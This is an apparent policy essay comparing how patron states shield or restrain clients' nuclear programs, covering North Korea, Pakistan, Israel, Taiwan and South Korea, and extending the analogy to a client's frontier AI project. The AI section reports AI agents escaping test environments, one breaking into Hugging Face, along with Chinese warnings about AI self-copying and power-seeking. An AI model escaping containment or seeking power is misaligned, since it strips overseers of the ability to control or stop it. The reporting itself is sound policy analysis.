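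Xi arrived in Pyongyang on 8 June for a two-day state visit, his first since 2019. On that earlier visit he promised to play a constructive part in denuclearization. Klug (2026) reports in *Chinese President Xi's silence on nuclear arms is a gift* that this time neither side mentioned denuclearization in its account, although Kim had just unveiled a new plant for making nuclear material and promised to expand his forces "at an exponential rate". North Korea said in its account that the two leaders had reached "a satisfactory consensus of views", a phrase the Stimson Center notes was missing after their 2025 meeting.

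China was also competing with Russia for influence in North Korea. Ellen Kim of the Korea Economic Institute told The Korea Times (*Summit shows China more focused on countering US influence*) that Beijing was avoiding anything that might provoke North Korea because it worried that Pyongyang's closer ties with Moscow would weaken China's position there. With both countries seeking good relations with him, Kim Jong Un could expect each to ask less of him.

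Russia has been blunter. On 24 September 2026, a deputy foreign minister, Andrei Rudenko, called for a revision of the UN's "open-ended" sanctions on North Korea, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. He also said that twenty years of sanctions had failed and that the West used them to apply economic pressure, according to the news site Infox. Four days later, a North Korean deputy foreign minister told the General Assembly that nothing could reverse his country's nuclear status, Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported. In October, a Russian envoy repeated at the UN that Moscow considered the denuclearization question closed, and blamed American military exercises, according to Sputnik.

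Russia cannot secure the revision Rudenko asked for by itself, because it would take a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. Russia can use its own veto to block new measures, but not to remove existing ones, so its practical options are to stop the monitoring and to ignore the bans.

Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, at the first summit of the three countries' leaders. Their declaration, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four short points. In the last, the leaders say that a nuclear war must never be fought and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, without naming any country. The declaration set no timetable, and Putin said it had no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi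 and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

Sydney Seiler, a former US intelligence officer for North Korea, told Radio Free Asia that Pyongyang had nothing to worry about in this wording. "Risk reduction" means lowering the chance of an accident or misjudgment without removing the weapons. For a country that already has the bomb, "preventing proliferation" means stopping it from passing the technology to others, which North Korea has repeatedly promised not to do. Seiler presumed that China and Russia had refused to include denuclearization because they saw it as unfair pressure on the North.

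The same words could mean much more for Iran, which has no known nuclear weapon. The three powers still agree, at least on paper, that new countries should not get the bomb. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin conclude historic summit* (2026) reports that before the meeting Xi also called for adherence to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognizes only five nuclear-weapon states, not including North Korea.

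### What China's silence means

One reading is that Beijing still wants denuclearization but has postponed it. The 2026 Brookings essay on "stabilization first", which Klug attributes to the Chinese scholar Jiyong Zheng, argues that China does not want other countries to treat North Korea's arsenal as normal. Doing so would encourage South Korea and Japan to seek their own nuclear weapons and bring US allies closer together. In Zheng's account, Beijing now favors a freeze, restraint and monitoring. South Korea's foreign ministry also insisted after the June summit that China still supported denuclearization. But almost nothing could disprove this reading. The goal has no date and Chinese officials no longer mention it to North Korea, so it has little effect on what China does.

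Tong Zhao, a Carnegie Endowment specialist on China's nuclear policy, told CNN after the 2025 summit, in a report carried by Egypt Independent, that China had "reluctantly but significantly" abandoned the pursuit of a nuclear-free peninsula. Seong-Hyon Lee, writing for the Lowy Institute, agrees that Beijing treats the arsenal as a fact to manage, but sees this as an admission of what it was already doing rather than a revolution in policy. Jamestown goes further and argues that Beijing now finds the weapons useful because they force Washington either to spend more on reassuring its allies or to let them go nuclear and take the blame. But China could exploit the arsenal without having wanted it, and its angry reaction to talk of a Japanese bomb suggests that it takes the danger of further proliferation seriously.

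A more sympathetic reading is that China has simply recognized that Kim will not disarm. Evans Revere, a former American diplomat, makes the factual part of this case in Brookings' *Is China committed to North Korean denuclearization?* He blames the lack of progress on Pyongyang, which refuses to discuss denuclearization and has made that refusal national policy. On this view, China's silence did not cause the deadlock, and speaking up would not end it. But Revere also calls that silence "cynical" and considers Beijing's commitment to denuclearization questionable, so his conclusion is close to Zhao's.

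These readings overlap, since a government can accept an arsenal because it thinks disarmament is hopeless without giving up the principle. They differ in what they imply China would do if it had a choice. If China has only postponed disarmament, we would expect it to push Kim to accept a freeze and to object to another nuclear test. If it has accepted the arsenal, we would expect it to do neither as long as Kim avoids a crisis. According to Yeo, China has done little since 2019 to press North Korea on either its weapons or its missiles, which supports Zhao's reading. But Beijing has not formally recognized North Korea as a nuclear state or asked the Council to repeal the demand that it disarm. Leif-Eric Easley, a professor in Seoul, told Klug that Xi's visit was "not a blank check". China most likely accepts the arsenal in practice without recognizing it in law, which avoids a quarrel with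 Pyongyang and leaves China free to condemn a South Korean or Japanese bomb.

### Washington's move toward risk reduction

The United States has also dropped denuclearization from its National Security Strategy. The 2017 strategy set the goal of "complete, verifiable and irreversible denuclearization", according to the Asia News Network's *'Denuclearisation' of Korean Peninsula eclipsed by US-China rivalry*, but the December 2025 strategy does not mention North Korea. It appeared a week after the Chinese white paper that left out denuclearization. Sino-NK's *Dropping Denuclearisation* (2025) argues that both documents reflect a shift of attention from North Korea to the US-China rivalry.

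American officials still say they want denuclearization, most recently and clearly in the White House statement of May 2026. But the Arms Control Association notes that the second Trump administration has said little about its North Korea policy beyond suggesting that talks should build on the declaration Trump and Kim signed in 2018. Yeo expects Washington to begin with risk-reduction measures, because Kim will not negotiate if Washington demands disarmament at the start. He adds that the administration would rather invest in North Korea than see it collapse, whereas some in Washington hoped for a collapse in the early 2000s.

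South Korea also changed its policy in July 2026, when its government stopped treating denuclearization as its first priority and began work on mutual concessions in return for a halt to the growth of North Korea's arsenal. President Lee had already proposed a plan to Trump to freeze, then reduce, then eliminate the arsenal, and Trump promised only to consider it. The two agreed in September to work on restarting talks with Pyongyang. In November Trump left China without meeting Kim, according to Euronews' *Trump leaves China without meeting North Korea's Kim Jong-un* (2026).

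Revere warns that limiting talks to risk reduction would mean accepting North Korea as a permanent nuclear state, with only the size of its arsenal and the rules for testing left to discuss. Others see such talks as the only kind Kim might attend. The American and Chinese positions are now closer than they were in 2017 because both governments have shifted.

The change also makes China's priorities harder to judge, because Beijing has not had to refuse a serious American demand for pressure on North Korea since the 2022 veto. Patricia Kim suggests that Washington could put the issue on its main agenda with China, alongside trade and fentanyl, but she thinks this is unlikely while trade dominates. Washington last gave North Korea that kind of priority in 2017, which was also the last year China agreed to new sanctions.

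## Whether other patrons do the same: the United States, Pakistan and Israel

American officials have spent years asking China to put North Korea's disarmament ahead of its other interests. The United States did not put nonproliferation first with Israel or with Pakistan, which received billions of dollars in American aid while building a bomb. But it did stop Taiwan and South Korea from developing nuclear weapons. China and Russia are therefore not the only patrons that have put nonproliferation second, and the American cases are useful because the same patron behaved both ways.

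### Pakistan and the Afghan war

After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Pakistan tried to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium from spent reactor fuel. American diplomats got the sale stopped. Meanwhile A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working in the Netherlands, had stolen designs for uranium centrifuges, and Pakistan was secretly buying the parts. In 1976 Congress passed the Symington Amendment, which barred aid to countries that acquired enrichment technology without accepting full international inspections. President Carter cut off aid under this law in April 1979, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Proliferation Activities and the Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission*.

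Even then, the United States limited its pressure on Pakistan. Documents in the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* show that the State Department ruled out embargoes in June 1979, partly because it worried about Pakistan's stability. Chinese officials give much the same reason for limiting pressure on North Korea.

Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December. On 26 December Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, sent the president *Reflections on Soviet Intervention in Afghanistan* (1979). He wanted the Afghan rebels to keep fighting, so the United States had to reassure Pakistan and encourage it to help them. According to the Congressional Research Service, he reportedly told Carter that this would require more guarantees and arms for Pakistan, and a decision that "our security policy cannot be dictated by our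 nonproliferation policy".

Carter agreed within days to resume military sales. A memorandum from Brzezinski to Secretary of State Cyrus Vance lists this among the president's decisions, along with a plan to urge Pakistan to put the nuclear problem "aside for solution later". General Zia-ul-Haq, Pakistan's ruler, knew he was in a strong bargaining position. In January 1980 he told the American ambassador that Carter had given the impression that the nuclear issue need not be an obstacle, according to Dawn's *Afghan war helped Pakistan keep nuclear option* (2018). He dismissed Carter's offer of $400 million as "peanuts".

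President Reagan offered Pakistan more aid. In 1981 Congress allowed him to waive the Symington Amendment and began to fund a six-year, $3.2 billion program. American intelligence repeatedly caught Pakistani agents trying to buy bomb components, and in July 1982 Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to confront Zia. Zia conceded that the information "must be true" but then denied everything. By December Secretary of State George Shultz was warning Reagan of "overwhelming evidence" that Zia was breaking his promises. According to the Wilson Center, officials feared that Zia might tell them the truth, because then they could not give Congress the assurances on which the aid depended.

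In 1985 Senator John Glenn wanted to end aid to Pakistan unless the president certified that it neither had nor was developing a nuclear weapon. The White House and its allies in Congress secured a weaker condition, the Pressler Amendment. It required the president to certify each year only that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device and that American aid would reduce the risk of Pakistan getting one. Pakistan could therefore do nearly all the work of building a bomb without losing its aid.

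A smuggling case tested another law in 1987, when US customs agents arrested Arshed Pervez, a Pakistani who was trying to buy a special steel used in centrifuges. The Solarz Amendment required an aid cut-off if a recipient government's agents smuggled nuclear goods out of the United States. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the US arms control agency, wanted Reagan to invoke it. The State Department objected that this would weaken Reagan in talks with Moscow over Afghanistan, and Reagan continued the aid, according to the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013). That August an American official told Zia that Pakistan appeared to have enriched uranium above 90 percent, although Zia had promised Reagan to stop at 5 percent.

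Pakistan had leverage of its own because it might stop helping the United States in Afghanistan, whereas North Korea's leverage over China comes largely from the danger that it might collapse. When American, Australian and British diplomats discussed a possible aid cut-off with a Pakistani official in 1986, the Australians and British suggested that Pakistan would respond by seeking an accommodation over Afghanistan, presumably with Moscow.

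The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush told Congress that he could no longer make the Pressler certification, and the United States suspended all military aid and most economic aid. Pakistani commentators said that Washington had enforced its law only when it no longer needed Pakistan, but the US government denied this. The timing mostly supports the commentators, although Bush certified Pakistan once after the Soviet withdrawal. Pakistan's program had also advanced, and American intelligence reportedly concluded in 1990 that it had made cores for bombs. But in 1987 Washington had found ways to excuse weapons-grade uranium. Most likely the evidence became harder to excuse at the same time as Washington lost its main reason for excusing it, which was the need for Pakistan's help against the Soviets in Afghanistan.

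The cut-off did not stop the program, and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Khan's network had begun selling enrichment technology to Iran in the late 1980s and, reportedly, to North Korea in the mid-1990s. Washington's indulgence of Pakistan therefore probably contributed to the Iranian and North Korean programs, which the United States later asked China and Russia to help stop.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States needed Pakistan's help again, this time against al-Qaeda. It offered a new five-year, $3 billion aid package and largely accepted Pakistan's refusal to let American intelligence officers question Khan. The commission that investigated the attacks argued that keeping Pakistan's weapons away from terrorists depended on supporting President Pervez Musharraf. American policy was now much closer to China's position on North Korea than it had been in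 the 1980s, because Washington feared what would happen to Pakistan's weapons if its government fell. In the 1980s Washington had mainly wanted Pakistan's help in a war, much as Russia has wanted North Korean ammunition.

Historians disagree about how completely Washington gave up on nonproliferation in Pakistan. *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux 2017) discusses a study by Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller, who argue that the United States never stopped trying. When it failed to keep Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from developing nuclear weapons, it pressed them to conceal the weapons and not to test. Hal Brands, one of the reviewers, suspects that Rabinowitz and Miller overstate this for Pakistan, and quotes Carter's defense secretary, Harold Brown, as saying that Washington would set its objections aside "for the time being". Another reviewer, Julia Macdonald, concludes that the United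 States did more than people usually think but was still gentler with allies it valued. Pakistan did not test until 1998, so the more modest aim had some success.

### Israel

President Kennedy tried to dissuade Israel from building a bomb and pressed for American visits to its reactor at Dimona. President Johnson agreed in 1968 to sell Israel F-4 fighter jets without making it join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In September 1969 President Nixon met Prime Minister Golda Meir alone. No official record of what they agreed is public. Historians infer from other documents that Nixon stopped pressing Israel to join the treaty, and that Meir promised Israel would neither test a weapon nor announce that it had one.

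Fear for the Israeli government's survival does not explain this well, since withholding some jets would hardly have brought down the state. Israel was a Cold War partner with strong support in Congress, and American officials believed that it either had the bomb or was very close to having it. The understanding also spared Nixon a public dispute over a program he was unlikely to reverse.

### Taiwan and South Korea

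In December 1975 American intelligence estimated that Taiwan could have a nuclear device as early as 1978 and South Korea by 1979, according to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010), but neither built one.

South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, began a secret nuclear weapons program in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew one of its two divisions from the country. His government arranged to buy a French reprocessing plant, as Pakistan did. American officials warned Seoul in 1975 that the purchase would endanger financing for a power reactor and the wider security relationship. Seoul canceled the purchase early the next year.

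The United States took longer to stop Taiwan's nuclear weapons program. In the late 1970s the Carter administration made Taiwan stop reprocessing work and shut down a research reactor, but Taiwan resumed weapons research in the 1980s. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing for the CIA fled to the United States, and Washington made Taiwan close the reactor for good.

Both governments faced a dangerous neighbor and had no other protector, so they had good reason to fear losing American support. *A Plum for a Peach?* cites an argument by Nuno Monteiro and Alexander Debs that a credible promise of protection is a patron's best tool against proliferation. The promise makes the client less afraid and a threat of abandonment more frightening, because a client left alone halfway to a bomb might be attacked. The promise need not be formal. The United States ended its defense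 treaty with Taiwan in 1980 but could still stop Taiwan's nuclear program in 1988, when Taiwan depended on American weapons and reactor fuel.

Pakistan had much less protection to lose. The United States had declined to support it in its wars with India in 1965 and 1971, and in 1980 Zia asked for a guarantee against Indian attack but did not get one. The 1990 cut-off took away money and weapons, but a government that sees the bomb as necessary for national survival can learn to manage without them.

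Washington also risked less with Taiwan and South Korea. Neither was supplying a guerrilla war on its behalf, and canceling a reprocessing plant would not have brought down either government. Both nuclear programs were at an early stage. Reviewers for H-Diplo/ISSF, a scholarly forum, were convinced by Nicholas Miller's argument in *Stopping the Bomb* that American sanctions limited proliferation from the mid-1970s. Those sanctions did not stop Pakistan, so their success depended on the target.

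### Kroenig's two theories

In *Force or Friendship?*, the political scientist Matthew Kroenig tests two explanations of why great powers resist some nuclear programs more than others. According to political relationship theory, states oppose nuclear weapons in the hands of enemies and worry less when friends have them. According to power-projection theory, a state opposes nuclear weapons in any country it could use military force against, because a nuclear-armed country is harder to invade or threaten. A state that could not use force against that country anyway loses little. The United States can send forces almost anywhere, so by this theory it should resist even a friend's nuclear program.

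Kroenig tested both theories against great-power policy from 1945 to 2000 and found some support for each, but significantly more for power projection. Neither theory alone explains the American cases. Power projection explains the pressure on Taiwan and South Korea, while friendship better explains policy toward Israel after 1969. American policy toward Pakistan reversed in 1979, 1990 and 2001, although the reach of American forces had hardly changed.

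Applied to China and Russia, the two theories predict the following.

| Patron and client | If friendship matters most | If power projection matters most | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| China and North Korea | Tolerance, except when relations are bad | Firm opposition, growing with China's military power | Sanctions votes up to 2017, then growing tolerance |
| Russia and North Korea | More tolerance as ties improve | Opposition, weaker when Russia's army is busy elsewhere | Sanctions votes up to 2017, then protection |
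| Russia and Iran | More tolerance as ties improve | Opposition, weaker when Russia's army is busy elsewhere | Sanctions votes up to 2010, then protection |
| China and Iran | More tolerance as ties improve | Little concern, since Iran is hard for China to reach | Votes for mild sanctions up to 2010, then protection |

China's policy toward North Korea is the biggest problem for the power-projection theory. According to a review of his earlier book, *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), Kroenig observed that China had once advocated proliferation to the developing world but became a strong supporter of nonproliferation as its power grew. China has become much stronger militarily since 2010, yet its opposition to North Korea's weapons has weakened. *A Plum for a Peach?* similarly objects that China has been able to send forces into Korea throughout the past three decades but has restrained North Korea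 only some of the time.

Friendship explains the timing better, because Xi Jinping and Kim Jong Un were on bad terms in 2017, when China enforced sanctions, and on good terms after 2018. But this explanation is partly circular, since the nuclear tests and the sanctions contributed to the bad relations.

*Retooling great power nonproliferation theory* (2021) concludes that neither the friendship theory nor the power projection theory fits China. It rejects the first because Beijing opposed its ally's bomb, and the second because China could not stop the program despite its superior strength. The second criticism seems misplaced, because Kroenig's power projection theory concerns whether a great power will oppose a bomb, not whether it can prevent one.

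Russia fits Kroenig's theory better. Kroenig thought Russia had become more willing to help countries such as Iran because its military reach had shrunk, and since 2022 the war in Ukraine has tied up most of its army. But Russia also grew closer to North Korea and Iran in those years, so both theories predict what it did. George Michael, who reviewed Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb*, thinks money was another large motive for Russia's nuclear assistance to Iran.

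Neither theory specifies how much a patron will risk to get what it wants. China could oppose North Korea's bomb for the reasons Kroenig gives and still refuse to cut off the oil, either because it fears a collapse or for other reasons analysts give for its restraint.

### Collusion between the superpowers

In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain how rival patrons can come to discipline their clients. They argue that most states prefer a world with few nuclear powers and will forgo the bomb if others do. A few want it regardless, and someone has to coerce them. The superpowers can do this only because there are so few such states. The two superpowers also have to cooperate, partly to share the burden and partly because neither wants to restrain its own clients while the other's acquire the bomb.

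Invented numbers illustrate the difficulty (Coe and Vaynman's own model is more elaborate). Suppose there are two patrons with one client each. A patron loses 3 points by disciplining its client, and both patrons gain 2 points for each client that stays without the bomb. If both act, each gains 4 and loses 3, for a net gain of 1. If only one acts, it has a net loss of 1 and the other gains 2. If neither acts, both get zero. Each would therefore prefer to leave the work to the other. They can still cooperate if they face the problem repeatedly and each stops disciplining its client when the other cheats. Cheating brings 2 points once and nothing afterwards, while cooperation brings 1 point every round, so cooperation is better if they expect it to last more than two rounds.

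Coe and Vaynman draw on archival records of how the superpowers negotiated and enforced the NPT, and on a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. They report that both support the theory, and conclude that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced proliferation. Some examples of such cooperation are well known. In 1977 the Soviet Union told Washington about a suspected nuclear test site in South Africa, and American pressure helped prevent a test. In 1985 Moscow persuaded North Korea to join the NPT by promising it power reactors.

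The historian Leopoldo Nuti, another reviewer in the forum introduced by Maddux, accepts that the superpowers colluded but disputes the reason. Coe and Vaynman think that trouble with newly nuclear allies, France for the United States and China for the Soviet Union, led both superpowers to collude. Nuti thinks Moscow worried mainly about West Germany, and that Washington changed course once Soviet missiles could reach the United States. Sharing control of nuclear weapons with European allies had strengthened the alliance, but it became too dangerous when a war in Europe could destroy American cities.

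West Germany fits either account. Moscow wanted it to remain without nuclear weapons, and Washington could offer it American troops, a nuclear guarantee and a voice in NATO's nuclear planning in return. West Germany signed the NPT in 1969. Taiwan is weaker evidence of collusion. Its nuclear program might have provoked a war with China, so Washington had its own reasons to stop it and needed little Soviet help to do so.

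North Korea lacked most of the conditions that made West Germany manageable. Moscow, which had brought North Korea into the NPT, recognized South Korea in 1990 and lost interest in supporting the North after the Soviet Union broke up. That left China as the main patron. According to *A Plum for a Peach?*, China has persistently refused to offer North Korea a credible guarantee backed by nuclear weapons, probably because it feared that Pyongyang would drag it into a war.

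In a study of China's policy between 1993 and 2016, Dong Sun Lee, Iordanka Alexandrova and Yihei Zhao doubt that a Chinese guarantee would have worked. North Korea was unwilling to risk subordination to a neighboring great power in return for protection. It had asked Chinese troops to leave soon after the Korean War. The researchers also say that fear of instability weakened China's sanctions threats, and that American dominance after the Cold War encouraged Beijing to leave the problem to Washington.

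The Soviet Union kept its Eastern European allies from acquiring nuclear weapons despite being next door to them, but it had troops stationed in several of them and could replace a disobedient government. China has had no such control over North Korea since Chinese troops left in 1958. In the invented example, if disciplining North Korea lowers China's payoff by 5 instead of 3, China has a net loss of 1 even when the United States does its full share. China would then need another reward to take part, such as the reassurance over Taiwan discussed earlier.

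The United States could also threaten to stop restraining South Korea and Japan. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that Beijing and Moscow have a selfish reason to revive nuclear cooperation, because nearby American allies might otherwise build their own arsenals. But Washington has mostly restrained those allies for its own reasons. As long as Beijing expects this restraint to continue, China gets the benefit without having to press North Korea in return.

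### When a patron disciplines a client

These cases suggest that one set of conditions determines whether a patron applies pressure and another determines whether the pressure works.

| Case | Did the patron urgently need the client's help? | Did the client rely on the patron's protection? | Pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1975–76 | No | Yes | Strong | Dropped the plant |
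| Taiwan, 1977–88 | No | Yes | Strong | Program ended |
| Pakistan, 1979 | No | Little | Aid cut | Program continued |
| Pakistan, 1981–89 | Yes | Partly | Mostly warnings | Program continued without a test |
| Pakistan, 1990 | No | Little | Aid cut | Kept its weapons |
| North Korea and China, 2017 | No | Partly | Strong | Paused testing, kept its weapons |
| North Korea and Russia, since 2023 | Yes | Partly | None | Arsenal still growing |

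A patron that urgently needs its client's help rarely presses it hard. West Germany is an important exception. The United States badly needed its help in the Cold War but could offer it a substitute for the bomb instead of punishing it. A patron must also believe it can apply enough pressure without bringing down a government it wants to keep. The United States could threaten to withhold a reactor loan from South Korea with little risk of toppling its government, but China cannot be sure the North Korean government would survive if China closed the oil pipeline.

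Pressure is most likely to succeed if the client has no weapon yet, relies on the patron for its defense and has no other patron to turn to. It is hard to tell which condition matters most, because South Korea and Taiwan met all three and there are few other cases. Pakistan had no weapon in 1979 and still resisted, so acting early was not enough by itself. Cooperation from a rival patron helps by removing the client's alternatives. North Korea has usually had two possible patrons, and since 2022 neither has shown much interest in helping the other restrain it.

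Iran is more promising in one respect, because it has no known nuclear weapon. But neither China nor Russia has promised to protect it, so they have no such promise to withdraw.

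## Would a patron help stop a client's AI project?

China and Russia have shielded their clients from pressure over nuclear weapons, and patrons might do the same over artificial intelligence. Suppose a client state started a frontier AI project, an effort to build AI systems at or near the most capable level in the world, and other governments thought it too dangerous to continue. They would want the patron's help, because the patron sells the client technology, protects it at the UN and could let forbidden goods through its ports. An argument by analogy predicts that the patron would refuse. It has four premises:

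1. The patron sees less danger in the project than its rivals do.
2. Stopping the project would endanger the client's government.
3. The patron profits from the project.
4. Rivalry makes it costly for the patron to act with the governments that want the project stopped.

Any one of these reasons, if strong enough, might lead a patron to refuse. No patron has publicly faced this choice, so the evidence comes from what governments say about AI, what they sell, and how they have treated clients with nuclear programs.

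### Would the patron be in danger too?

A client's nuclear weapons mainly threaten the client's enemies, and Chinese officials could tolerate North Korea's weapons partly because they did not think they were intended for use against China. Some uses of AI would also mainly threaten the client's enemies. If a client used an advanced system to break into American power grids, its patron might even benefit.

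Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot correct or stop it. A system that copied itself onto computers abroad could spread to friendly countries as well as hostile ones. A patron therefore has more to fear from a client's AI project than from a client's bomb, if the patron's leaders think the project could cause loss of control.

Chinese official writing increasingly treats loss of control as possible. *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. During an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI progress, AI might develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival. The essay adds that such risks ignore borders and that no country can contain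 them alone. The journal's website repeated the warning on 27 November in *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*

According to the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The blogger adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's view rather than a change of policy, and that the essay does not call for slowing down.

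The essay's proposals would not help anyone stop a client's project either. *Qiushi* calls on governments to respect each state's right to regulate AI in its own way. It proposes that cooperation start with uncontroversial subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. It also blames unnamed countries for destroying trust by restricting exports and forming exclusive clubs. A Chinese diplomat could use each of these points to oppose a Security Council resolution against an Iranian data center.

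Beijing's fear also depends on whose AI it is. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that advanced American models could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. China likewise objects more to a Japanese bomb than to a North Korean one. A column in the same newspaper, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), argues that Beijing worries less about rogue AI than about people using AI to tear society apart. If Beijing mainly fears misuse, a friendly government's project would look fairly safe to it.

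Some Chinese confidence that AI can be controlled rests on the power of the state. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue system by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining those responsible. China could not do this in another country. An official who trusts Beijing to control a data center in Guizhou has less reason to trust Tehran to control one in Isfahan, so a client's project should look more dangerous to that official than a Chinese one.

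### Has China acted on its warnings?

China has written loss of control into its guidance for AI developers. A 2024 framework drawn up under the country's internet regulator said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. The 2025 version added that this could follow a sudden leap in AI's intelligence. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, report that Alibaba, Huawei and many leading experts contributed to the framework, which recommends "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. They think it was written mainly for a Chinese audience, which makes it better evidence of real concern than a speech at the UN. But the framework is not binding, and they judged that Beijing still gave more weight to developing AI than to its risks.

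More specific guidelines came in May 2026 for AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The guidelines tell developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behavior, and name "operational loss of control" as a risk. Chinese scientists' monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety also rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to the research group Concordia AI, cited in a Jewish World Review column.

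These measures have not slowed Chinese AI companies, which still release their most capable models for anyone to download. Reuters reports that one such model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, bypassed restrictions in a British government test environment in August 2026. American systems did worse in July, when OpenAI agents escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

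In September Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, proposed slowing frontier development, and the Chinese foreign ministry called the proposal "fearmongering". Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, point out that Amodei had also called for tighter controls on chip exports to China, and that Chinese state media attacked this part far more than the slowdown itself. They found that Chinese technical and policy experts were skeptical of a slowdown but did not reject it outright. Some influential policy experts told them they were interested in slowing down.

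The United States is not clearly more willing than China to slow AI development. Before Xi visited in September, President Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". The visit produced a government dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, but neither side agreed to slow development, according to Channing Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* China's refusal to slow its own companies is therefore weak evidence that it fears AI less than the United States does.

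All this conduct concerns domestic AI. Chinese leaders condemned North Korea's nuclear tests for years while protecting its government, so their warnings about AI are weak evidence of what they would demand of a client. Better evidence would be a decision to refuse a sale or delay a model's release because a foreign user might lose control of an AI system.

### Russia's position

Vladimir Putin has both warned about AI and promoted it. According to Rossiyskaya Gazeta, he said at the Valdai forum on 1 October 2026 that AI had already, in one case, made a decision based on its own idea of what was expedient. He saw this as an issue for military as well as civilian AI. But he said nobody could stop technical progress, and asked how states could protect their digital sovereignty without falling behind. According to RT, he said the world needed to agree on rules in time.

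After meeting Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Putin said all three had agreed to pay attention to certain uses of AI so that they would not threaten security, RT reported. A week later he promised to spread AI to every part of the economy and people's lives, according to Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026).

Russian diplomats sound most worried about American dominance. In October a deputy foreign minister, Alexander Alimov, criticized Washington's decision to rename AI "super intelligence", saying the new term departs from the principle of human control (Sputnik, *Russia Concerned About US Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). He also complained that a few states and corporations were accumulating the technology, and that "illegitimate unilateral sanctions" were becoming normal. A government with these concerns might welcome a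 client's AI project as a counterweight to the United States.

Russia does not make advanced AI chips in quantity, so it has little to withhold from a client. Its cooperation would matter mainly in the Security Council and at its own borders.

### AI that keeps a government in power

Some governments already rely on AI for internal control and defense. The Washington Institute's *Iran and the AI Threats We Cannot See* describes growing evidence that Iran and its proxies use AI, especially open-weight models, for warfare, repression and propaganda. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), so anyone with suitable computers can run or alter the models. North Korean state media showed Kim Jong Un inspecting AI-equipped attack drones in March 2025.

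A government that relies on AI to identify protesters or guide its drones could be in danger if it lost those tools during a crisis. A patron that wants to keep that government in power would hesitate to cut off its access to them, as China has hesitated to close the oil pipeline to North Korea.

Stopping a frontier AI project need not threaten the client's government, because no government depends on a system that it has not yet built. Surveillance cameras and drones also run on much smaller models, so the police and army could keep their existing tools if the project stopped. The closest nuclear parallel is the reprocessing plant that South Korea gave up without its government falling.

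The distinction could be hard to draw in practice. A data center that trains a large model can also process camera footage, so a client could describe any cut in its chip supply as a threat to public order, and the patron might not know whether to believe it. The client would also depend more on the project if it succeeded and the country's ministries and army began to use the new system. Stopping the project early would therefore endanger the client's government less than stopping it late.

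Leaders might also come to see frontier AI as a guarantee of survival, as North Korea's leaders see nuclear weapons. Iran's leaders have more reason than most to see it that way, because no patron fought for them in either recent war. This would make Iran resist harder, but stopping the project would leave its government no weaker than before, because it would lose only a guarantee it had hoped to gain.

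A patron also has to consider what the other governments want. In August 2026 the United States announced an "Economic D-Day" against Iran, with technology among five sectors newly exposed to secondary sanctions, according to Al-Monitor's *Economic D-day's tech risks* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the sanctions and the naval blockade together were meant to "collapse this regime", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Trump's Economic D-Day Threatens Everyone Except China* (2026). If Washington included an AI chip ban in such a package, Beijing could reasonably treat it as part of an attempt to overthrow Iran's government. A separate ban, with a promise to lift it once the project ended, would give Beijing less reason to refuse to help.

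### Chips, cloud services and models

A patron's influence over a client's AI project depends on what the patron supplies. The client needs chips to train a model, and it can buy them or rent them from a cloud company. It can also save years of work by starting from someone else's model.

| What the patron supplies | What it can do later | What it loses by stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Stop new deliveries, repairs and software updates | Future sales |
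| Cloud services | Watch for large training runs and cut off access at once | Rent, and its reputation as a reliable supplier |
| Use of a model on the patron's own servers | Close the account | Fees |
| Downloadable weights | Withhold the next model | Its companies' worldwide strategy, if they stop publishing |

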